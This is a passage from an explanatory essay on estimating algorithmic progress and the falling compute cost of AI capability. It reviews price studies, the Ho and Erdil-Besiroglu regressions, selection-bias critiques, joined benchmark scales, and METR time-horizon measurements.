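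Prices can change a lot while the compute stays the same. According to The Signal, a daily AI newsletter, the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a version of its V4-Pro model in August 2026 at $0.87 per million output tokens, and within days was charging $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak times. Hardware can also do more work without faster arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

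Tokens also vary in price, and probably in compute. Coding agents read the same material repeatedly, and the provider can store and reuse most of the computation from reading it, so these "cached" tokens are cheap. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cached tokens made up 90% of an agent's total tokens at its lowest thinking effort but 27% of its cost, at list prices for the model Kimi K3. The tokens the agent wrote made up under 4% of the total but over half of the cost.

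Average prices also depend on which models people buy. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, showing that the average price American firms paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September. But the share of usage going to the leading models fell from about 53% to 45% in roughly the last month of that period, so part of the drop in price comes from firms switching to cheaper models.

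A model with higher token prices can cost less per task. The Signal also describes a test by AlphaSense, a financial research company, on 246 analysis tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did better work than Kimi K3 at about 13% lower total cost because it used fewer output tokens, although each million cost twice as much ($30 against $15).

### Cheaper scores and more expensive leaders

Gundlach and colleagues avoided some of these problems by measuring the price of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token. They collected prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. They then used a regression to estimate how fast the price fell at a fixed score. Their main results include only "best-value" models, which no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

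| Benchmark | Models included | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Best-value | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| | Best-value, open-weight | 4.6-fold | 2.2 to 9.6 |
| | All open-weight | 1.2-fold | 0.6 to 2.4 |
| AIME | Best-value | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| | Best-value, open-weight | 4.7-fold | 1.9 to 11.3 |
| | All open-weight | 2.7-fold | 1.4 to 5.2 |
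| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Best-value | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The price is estimated to fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The software result is too uncertain to rule out a rise, and the findings depend heavily on the sample. Among all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, the price may not have fallen at all.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so sellers compete directly and their markups are probably thin. The fall in these models' prices should therefore be closer to the fall in their costs. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues took the best-value open-weight figures and divided them by 1.43, the yearly improvement in what a dollar of hardware buys. This leaves an improvement of about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, defined broadly to include better data and distillation.

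That 3-fold figure is the price record's closest estimate of the fall in compute needed to run models, but it doesn't measure that fall directly. Fuller use of each chip would also lower prices, and the hardware adjustment may not capture it. A developer can also cut the compute per answer by using more compute in training, as in the Hex experiments, and this would look like pure progress in a record of the prices charged for using models.

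The rate at which prices fall depends on the score held fixed, as it did for image recognition. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given level of performance fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the threshold. Gundlach and colleagues think their estimates are lower partly because Epoch AI compared prices per token, which leaves out the growing number of tokens that newer models use.

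Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model scored best at the time on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This cost can rise even as the cost of reaching a given score falls. Suppose that last year's best score cost $1 to reach then and costs 10 cents now, while this year's best score costs $10. Someone who still needs only last year's score now pays a tenth as much, while someone who always uses the leading model pays ten times as much. The first person can reasonably say that requirements fell, and the second that they rose.

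Some of the progress on benchmarks came from spending more per question. On GPQA Diamond, best-value models improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test fixed. The effect was much smaller on AIME, where a model with a 10-cent budget did about as well as one with a $1 budget had three months earlier.

### Price per token and price per task

Louis Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tried to build a price index for the whole market, like one a statistical agency might publish. An index that follows each model's own list price fell only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, because companies seldom change the price of a model already on sale and instead release a better one at a similar price. Zhu therefore estimated each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks and calculated how the price of a given capability changed. By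 his main method, it fell about 40% a year, with an interval from 10% to 59%.

The index fell only because models got better, since the average list price rose slightly. The whole fall came in 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Some of the benchmarks may have leaked into the models' training data. When Zhu left out six benchmarks that looked suspicious, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the yearly fall by one of his methods shrank from 59% to 32%.

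A fall of 40% a year is far slower than the 5- to 10-fold annual fall (80% to 90%) that Gundlach and colleagues found. Zhu's index covers models at all prices, while theirs follows the best value, but this can't fully explain the gap, because the lowest price among models above the median capability at the start of his period also fell by only about 37% a year. The two studies also cover different months, and one measures the price of tokens while the other measures the price of completing a test. Zhu cites a faster estimate from an Epoch AI report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman (2026), which found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

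The first version of *The Price of Intelligence*, from August 2026, claimed that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use was growing faster than token prices were falling. Zhu withdrew this claim in the November version. His three estimates of the yearly change in quality-adjusted price per task are a rise of about 36% (measured from April 2025), a rise of about 120% (from September 2025) and a fall of about 38% (from March 2026). The estimates use different methods as well as different starting dates, and the interval around each one includes both rises and falls.

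Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model used per task, taken in July or August 2026, and applied it to all the earlier months. If a model had come to use fewer tokens over its life, his data would show the lower count for every month. His data also include only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest for their performance in Emberson and Roodman's data, so he can't use them to test the thirteenfold fall. He recommends counting tokens every month. For coding agents, one run per month would not be enough, because *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the same model can use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. It also found that runs with more tokens did not succeed more often.

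## Estimates from records of published models

Records of training compute go back to the 1950s, while prices for language models go back only a few years. Researchers can use the compute records to estimate how compute requirements have changed without retraining models. They collect the compute, score and release date of published systems and look for a pattern.

### How much compute leading systems used

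The longest record is *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which estimates the training compute of 123 "milestone" systems published since 1952 but contains no benchmark scores. Where a paper described the network and its training in enough detail, Sevilla and colleagues counted the operations. Otherwise they multiplied training time by chip speed. According to Epoch AI's summary, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), they often assumed that chips ran at 10% of their top speed, and often guessed the chip from the year of publication.

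| Systems | Number | Doubling time of training compute (months) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Regular-scale, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-scale, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 |

Growth in training compute sped up around 2010, as deep learning took over, but Sevilla and colleagues found no jump in the amount of compute then. The jump came in late 2015 with AlphaGo, when large companies began to train systems with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the trend for other systems. AlphaGo and many of the smaller systems of the time used deep learning, so bigger budgets probably explain the jump better than a new method does.

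The estimated growth rate of training compute depends on which systems are in the sample. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found that compute doubled every 3.4 months across 15 systems. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven later models and argued that growth had stalled, since GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues think both analyses mixed two separate trends, one for regular models and one for large ones. But they sorted the systems by intuition, justified the sorting afterwards with a statistical test, and say they are not confident in the distinction.

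The slower growth among the largest systems did not last, at least for language models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows 5-fold a year (90% interval 4- to 6-fold), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Compute use at the frontier can grow 5-fold a year even while the compute needed to reach any fixed score falls. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter puts that fall at roughly 3-fold a year for pre-training. If both rates held for two years, matching the old leading system would take a ninth of the compute it originally used, while the new leading system would use 25 times as much as the old one did.

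The essay argues that better algorithms make large training runs more worthwhile because each run should produce a better model, which it calls the performance effect. The same algorithms also let more developers afford the old level of performance, which it calls the access effect. DeepSeek-V3, for example, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. The essay predicts that the techniques behind V3 will also help at the largest scales, and so encourage more spending.

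Spending on AI compute rose more than 1,000-fold while algorithms improved, so efficiency gains do not always reduce spending. This does not show that efficiency caused the increase, since investors might have paid for bigger runs anyway. According to the essay, the pattern could also end. Spending on computers grew as a share of the American economy until 2000, then shrank as the market became saturated.

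Sevilla's record has no scores, so researchers can't use it to determine whether deep learning needed more or less compute than the methods it replaced. The studies that add scores start in 2012, when the shift to deep learning was already under way, so they mostly measure progress within deep learning.

### Adding scores for image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates for different accuracy targets came from a formula they fitted to more than a hundred published ImageNet models. They left out networks designed by automated search and later copies of old models. The formula is

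accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, C is effective compute and D is effective data. Because the two parts multiply, a model with plenty of compute but too few images still does badly. Each part depends on the year as well as on the amount used:

C = a + a_year × (year − 2012) + a_compute × ln(compute)

D = b + b_year × (year − 2012) + b_data × ln(images)

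The formula uses the year as a proxy for better algorithms. If a 2018 model beats a 2014 model that had the same compute and the same images, the formula counts the difference as four years of algorithmic progress.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a_year at 0.159 and a_compute at 0.154. Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107, to C. Algorithmic progress adds 0.159 a year, so it matches a doubling of compute in about 0.67 years, or eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled data to measure the uncertainty, the average was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 months. These limits correspond to compute requirements falling about 10-fold and 1.4-fold a year.

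For data, the yearly improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. The formula also assumes a constant rate of progress, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their data can't show whether the rate was constant.

#### Dividing the credit

They also asked how much of the gain in accuracy came from algorithms and how much from compute and data. As with Ord's split between RL and longer answers, the result depends on which change is counted first. In an invented example, an old model gets 60%. Better algorithms alone would bring it to 70%, more compute alone to 65%, and both together to 85%. Algorithms then account for 10 points of the gain if they are counted first and 20 if they are counted second.

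| Order | Credit to algorithms | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms first | 10 points | 15 points |
| Compute first | 20 points | 5 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 15 points | 10 points |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only.*

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is the average credit a factor gets over every possible order of adding the factors. By this measure, algorithms account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but only 25% of that from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later and much larger model. Overall, *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) attributes roughly 45% of the improvement to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data.

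Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of order, but it needs scores for models that nobody trained, such as one with 2012 algorithms and 2021 compute, so the fitted formula supplies them. The shares also describe points of accuracy, so they don't show how much compute was saved at any particular score.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to text. It collected more than 400 language models scored on three old test sets, two made from Wikipedia articles and one called Penn Treebank. The score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. About 230 of the models had enough published detail to use.

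Their formula starts from DeepMind's Chinchilla work, in which a model's loss has one part that shrinks as the network grows and another that shrinks as the training text grows:

loss = A / (effective weights)^α + B / (effective text)^β

Effective weights and effective text are the actual amounts, each multiplied by its own factor that grows exponentially over time. Training compute is about 6 × weights × text, so if the actual weights and text stay fixed, effective compute grows at the sum of the two factors' growth rates.

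| | Yearly fall in log loss | Exponent (α or β) | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.004 | 0.068 | 0.06 |
| Text | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.90 |
| Compute | | | 0.96 |

At a rate of 0.96 a year, the compute needed for a given score halves about every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten best gave a median of 7.8 months.

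Almost all the progress seems to come from using text better, but the data can't really separate this from the other source of progress. Neither source's yearly improvement is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself. When the fit attributes more progress to one, it attributes less to the other, and only the total is fairly stable. The total also includes gains from better training text, because the formula can't distinguish cleaner data from a better algorithm.

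#### The 22,000-fold figure

The 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain comes from Ho and colleagues. They calculated it by applying their halving time to the whole period from 2014 to 2023, an extrapolation they call naive. They observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold between any two models in their data.

The total gain depends heavily on both the rate and the length of the period. Halving every 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400-fold over nine years and about 20,000-fold over ten. Over nine years, the two ends of the 95% interval give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. Gundlach's total of 3,360-fold is well inside that range, so the gap between the two studies may not need an explanation.

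Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, which accounts for slightly under two thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. A Shapley value analysis attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in perplexity to compute scaling and 5% to 40% to algorithms.

Ho and colleagues also made a more direct check, with mixed results. They picked three models and measured how much less compute later models used to reach about the same perplexity. The halving time was 14.9 months at the level of Nvidia's Megatron-LM, 5.9 months at GPT-2's and 6.9 months at that of DeepMind's Gopher. They preferred the formula partly because there were few models to compare at each level.

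### When developers choose their own compute

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that fitting a formula to published models may give the wrong rate however many models there are. His argument goes like this:

1. Ho's formula makes the quality of algorithms depend only on the date, so every developer in a given year has equally good ones.
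2. In reality some developers have better algorithms than others, and the data don't record which.
3. Developers choose how much compute and text to use after learning how good their algorithms are, for example from small experiments.
4. Hidden quality therefore goes along with the amount of compute or text, and the formula gives the credit for one to the other.

In a reply to Byrnes's post on algorithmic progress, one commenter compared three families of models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. Gopher, from 2021, matched two families from 2023 with roughly a tenth of the compute, whereas a formula based on dates would predict that the newer models needed less. Byrnes suggested that Gopher's much larger collection of books might explain the difference.

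The error can go in either direction. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most text, the formula attributes too much of the improvement to text and understates progress. But a developer with better algorithms might be able to release a leading model without a huge training run, and leave the huge runs to weaker competitors. The formula would then underestimate the effect of text and overstate progress. Whitfill says it is hard to know which is true.

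Whitfill's comparison of two values of β suggests that Ho's estimate of the rate of progress is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of text while keeping the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho's formula gives about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, so a β nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the two values could differ for many other reasons.

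Ho and colleagues had already noticed the low exponents and think the range of their data is the likely cause. About 80% of the models with known compute fall between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, where formulas with very different exponents produce curves of similar slope. Another possible cause is that their formula, unlike the experimental one, has no floor below which loss can't fall, but when they added one, the exponents hardly changed.

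A ninefold error seems too large to fit the other evidence. It would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, so all the progress from 2014 to 2023 would total less than 3-fold. Retraining experiments and published training runs suggest that the switch to transformers alone produced a larger gain. Gundlach's total of 3,360 over 11 years implies a halving time of about 11 months, which would make Ho's rate only about a third too fast. However, Gundlach's total also relies on a long extrapolation.

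Whitfill also simulated the problem using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho's data, a true rate of progress of 45% a year, and hidden differences in quality between developers. The fitted rate was 16.5% a year when quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He warns against taking the size of these errors too seriously, because it depends on how much he assumed developers differ.

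He proposes two remedies. Researchers could assign compute or algorithms at random in experiments, so that quality can't influence the choice. Or they could look for what economists call an instrument, something that changed how much compute a developer used without changing its algorithms. A late delivery of chips might be an example, if the developer didn't also use the delay to improve its methods.

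### One switch that looks like years of progress

Byrnes has a different objection to the same estimate, based on Gundlach's finding that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he imagines that this advantage is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, and that developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only make them bigger. He argues that Ho's method would count the tenfold increase as better algorithms. He puts this apparent improvement at 50% a year, though tenfold over seven years is closer to 39%.

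The illusion could arise because Ho's main formula uses the same exponents for every kind of network. If transformers gain more from scale than those exponents imply, the large transformers of later years perform better than the formula predicts. Because those models are also the newest, fitting the formula would attribute their extra performance to their date instead of their scale.

One reader replied that the method might not make this mistake, because the data include many models from different years and at different scales. In Byrnes's imaginary world, a small transformer from 2025 would be no better than one of the same size from 2018, so the method would attribute no improvement to release date. That is right in principle, but the same reader noted that newer models in the data tend to be bigger, which makes the effects of date and size hard to separate.

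Ho and colleagues also tried letting the exponents change over time. Those versions predicted results for models left out of the fit about as well as the main version, so the data aren't enough to tell whether algorithms improved by a constant factor or gained more from scale.

Their estimate for the transformer also fits Byrnes's suspicion. They put its gain at 6.6-fold for runs of 10^22 FLOP and 7.2-fold for runs of 10^25. The gain barely changes with scale because they assume that transformers cut the loss by a fixed percentage. If the real gain grows with scale, as Gundlach's retraining suggests, their formula would attribute the rest to another variable, most likely the date.

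Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, other than the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than 10-fold, or around 30% a year, though he describes himself as far from an expert. Gundlach points out in the comments that his own study and Ho's both stop in 2023, so neither covers newer inventions such as Muon.

Byrnes is also sceptical of an estimate by Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, that better algorithms and better use of hardware together gave a gain of about 4-fold a year by 2025. He suspects double counting. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then drop to 40% when it buys more chips, because they are hard to connect. If its engineers bring it back to 60%, they could call that a 1.5-fold improvement. But anyone who also counts the new chips at 60% has already included that gain. Byrnes is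 guessing, because Amodei did not break down the 4-fold figure.

### From 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year

In early 2026 Anson Ho, the first author of the language-model study, reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter. The published estimates for pre-training, including their error bars, range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. He calls Whitfill's argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper.

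The review separates two ways of using the records. One is to fit a formula, as in the studies above. The other is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and draw a line through their training compute over time. The second method needs fewer assumptions, but often only a handful of models qualify. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models alone would give an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

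A single team can get quite different results depending on its method. Ho's 2025 study with other colleagues estimated that compute efficiency improved 6-fold a year using its main method, 20-fold using a simpler regression and about 10-fold by comparing models directly. Whitfill and two co-authors estimated a 3-fold improvement, with an interval from 2 to 40. Benchmarks may also make progress look too fast, because developers can train a model to do well on a test without making it equally useful elsewhere.

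Ho still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely. In one comparison, gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same training compute. From this, he estimates progress of 2- to 5-fold a year. His best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says this guess might change from one day to the next.

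The guess of 10 is consistent with his earlier estimate of about 3, which covered only pre-training up to 2023 and measured how well models predict text. The newer figure includes reasoning training, which improves scores on maths and coding far more than it improves text prediction.

### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest estimates of progress come from measuring how quickly later developers match an old score. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at models released between 2023 and 2025 and included post-training. It drew a line through the models most efficient in training compute at each date, and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Ho's review lists what seems to be the same analysis, with an overall guess of 20-fold and an interval from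 2- to 200-fold.

A line through the most efficient models probably exaggerates the rate. A model can get onto that line because its compute estimate is too low, or because its developers trained it with the test in mind. The line also leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer. In the discussion of MIRI's figure, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, questioned the method's reliability but agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for catch-up progress.

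A developer who is catching up has help that the first developer to reach a score lacked. It knows the score is possible and may know roughly how others reached it. It can also use distillation, which, as Ho points out, lets a developer match existing capabilities with less compute but not exceed them with the same compute. He thinks distillation may partly explain how DeepSeek got close to OpenAI's o1 within months, with less training compute.

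Progress at the frontier means that the best new score takes less compute than it would have with last year's methods. This is much harder to measure, because someone would have to train a model with last year's methods at a far larger scale than anyone tried. Ho notes, for example, that records can't show how well GPT-4 would have done with ten times more compute and the techniques of its day.

Frontier progress could be slower than catch-up progress, because distillation doesn't help the leader much. But an invention like the transformer, whose gain grows with scale, could save more compute at the frontier than when matching an old score. So it is risky to assume that the two rates are equal, or even that the frontier rate is always lower.

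The choice between frontier and catch-up rates makes a big difference to estimates of effective compute. If the compute of leading models grows 5-fold a year and software improves 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Using MIRI's catch-up rates instead gives 80- to 300-fold, but much of that gain may be available only to developers following others. The catch-up rate is right for estimating when a smaller company could afford to train a model as good as today's best. A forecast like Cotra's needs the frontier rate, because nobody has yet built the system whose compute she was estimating.

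## Joining benchmarks that old and new systems do not share

Estimates from published models still require old and new systems to share a test, but recent benchmarks tend to saturate within a year or two. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this leaves no benchmark that can show a long-term trend.

Each test also distinguishes models only within a limited range of ability. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable. At the other end, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of everyday reasoning.

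*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the source of the 6-fold yearly gain in the previous section, deals with this by putting all models and all tests on one scale of ability. Its formula is

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

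The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing. They looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores they had. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does stretching the whole scale while shrinking the slopes to match. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so it doesn't assume that models improve with either.

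### Two tests and one shared model

In an invented example, an old model took only test A, a new model took only test B, and one model in between took both, which links the two tests.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 27% | not taken |
| Shared model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | not taken | 73% |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only.*

Turning the formula round gives

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α.

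If test A has difficulty 0 and slope 1, the old model's capability is −1 and the shared model's is 2. Suppose test B also has slope 1. The shared model's score of 12% on B puts it 2 units below B's difficulty, so B's difficulty is 4. The new model's score of 73% puts it 1 unit above B's difficulty, at 5. The new model is therefore 6 units ahead of the old one, although no test was run on both.

To convert the 6-unit difference into compute, suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 1 unit, and that the new model used 10,000 times as much compute as the old one. The extra compute then accounts for 4 units. The other 2 units match the effect of using 100 times as much compute, so the compute-equivalent gain is 100.

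But the slope of 1 for test B was a guess. If the slope is 2, B's difficulty is 3, the new model's capability is 3.5, and the gap is 4.5. The gain is then only about 3. One shared model can't determine both the difficulty and the slope of the new test, though a second could in principle. For example, a model that scored 73% on A should score about 5% on B if the slope is 1 and about 2% if it is 2. On a test of 100 questions, those scores differ by only three right answers, which could easily be luck.

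The shared model's score on test A matters just as much. If it had been 95% instead of 88%, everything on test B would move up by about 1 unit, and the gain of 100 would become roughly 1,000. A seven-point difference near the top of a test shifts the link about as much as a 23-point difference in the middle.

### From capability to compute

The real conversion assumes that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

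C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. To find k, the researchers used families of models, each trained by one developer at several sizes with the same recipe. Only three families, all Meta's Llama models, had enough data, and each had four models. The average k was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

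| Family that sets the slope | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The full range, from 1 to 50, is wide mainly because k is uncertain. A low k means that compute helped little, so the formula attributes more of the improvement to software. Dividing by a low k then converts each unit of that improvement into more compute. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they instead estimated k from every model with a compute figure, it rose to 0.22 and the yearly fall shrank to 2.7-fold. That version probably overstates the effect of compute, because it doesn't account for release dates.

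Even with the benchmarks joined, the measured fall in compute depends on the capability threshold. As a check, the researchers measured how fast compute fell within each of ten overlapping capability bands. It fell 300- to 400-fold a year around the level of Claude 2, but 2-fold a year around the level of o1. This is the opposite of the pattern in image recognition, where compute fell faster at harder targets. However, each band holds only 6 to 12 models, and the researchers don't trust the individual figures.

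### Where the links break

Epoch AI now publishes an updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, built from 41 benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it has no maximum. A model is included only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end are uninformative. Scores rise much faster with the index on some tests than on others. By Epoch AI's figures, going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 index points on WeirdML, a machine-learning test, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

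Two versions of the same index can be incompatible when they share too little data. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few models have been tested on both the private and the public benchmarks, so nobody can compare Anthropic's scores directly with the published index. The choice of models also affects the results. METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic, discussed in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, used the index to estimate how much faster AI was improving than before. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

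The difficulty of a test is hard to estimate when no model can yet pass it, because scores close to zero look much the same whether the test is slightly or far out of reach. The Rosetta researchers think their method makes the newest tests seem harder than they are.

A single number for ability is also a simplification. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. This is tolerable when comparing chatbots of one generation, since the formula predicts most scores fairly well. It's a much bigger problem across a change of paradigm, because the tests' difficulty estimates come entirely from language models' results. A method of another kind might find test B easy and test A impossible, so "more capable" would have no single meaning.

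This is one reason the chain doesn't extend to systems from before deep learning. The other is that those systems were never run on the tests. The oldest of the 38 benchmarks, a word-prediction test called LAMBADA, dates from 2016, four years after AlexNet. Scores are scarce even for early language models, and the main analysis leaves out everything before 2023. Adding the earlier scores, about 100 of them, lowered the estimated yearly rise in capability from 0.55 units to 0.42. The extended scale also puts the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1 unit and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at only 0.6, although most users remember the earlier step as the larger one.

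Giving old tests to new models would not extend the chain back to a system that only reads handwritten digits. A modern chatbot can also read digits, so the two could be compared directly at the digit reader's score, without a chain. But the digit reader has no general ability to place on the index. Epoch AI warns that even today's highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very good in their own field.

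### Task length in place of a score

METR's time horizon replaces the test score with the length of a task. The original study combined three sets of tasks, from software chores that take a person a second to research problems that occupy an expert for eight hours. Skilled people did many of the tasks under timed conditions, and AI systems then attempted them several times each. METR models the results as

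chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is how long the task takes a person and h is the AI's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β here belongs to the AI system, not to the test.

This is nearly the Rosetta formula, with log h as capability and log t as difficulty, but difficulty here comes from timing people, so even a task that no AI can do has a place on the scale. The two measures agree fairly well. The Rosetta researchers found that a model's horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its capability score. For GPT-5, with C = 2.65, this gives about 180 minutes, and METR's own estimate is about three hours.

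A January post by METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR acknowledges several limits of this measure. The horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, and an AI usually finishes them much faster, so it does not show how long an AI can work by itself. It applies mainly to software and research tasks, and is 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer. It also assumes a 50% success rate, which is too low for many jobs.

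As with the linked tests, the most capable models are the hardest to place. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it passes. Claude Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest tasks, and the interval around its estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) showed how much the central estimate changes with choices that have little to do with the model's skill at long tasks.

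| Analysis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks with published solutions | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The 9-hour figure looks backwards because a better performance gives a shorter horizon. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the fit allows for those failures by making the curve shallower, which keeps it above 50% for longer. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its method, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

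Human time isn't always a good guide to difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A researcher who plots horizon against compute would see a burst of efficiency between 2 and 30 minutes that comes mostly from the choice of tasks.

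Errors that affect all the human times equally matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A compute comparison should also hold despite that kind of error, because two models with measured horizons of one hour are still matched if the true figure for both is 2.3 hours. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had worked on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

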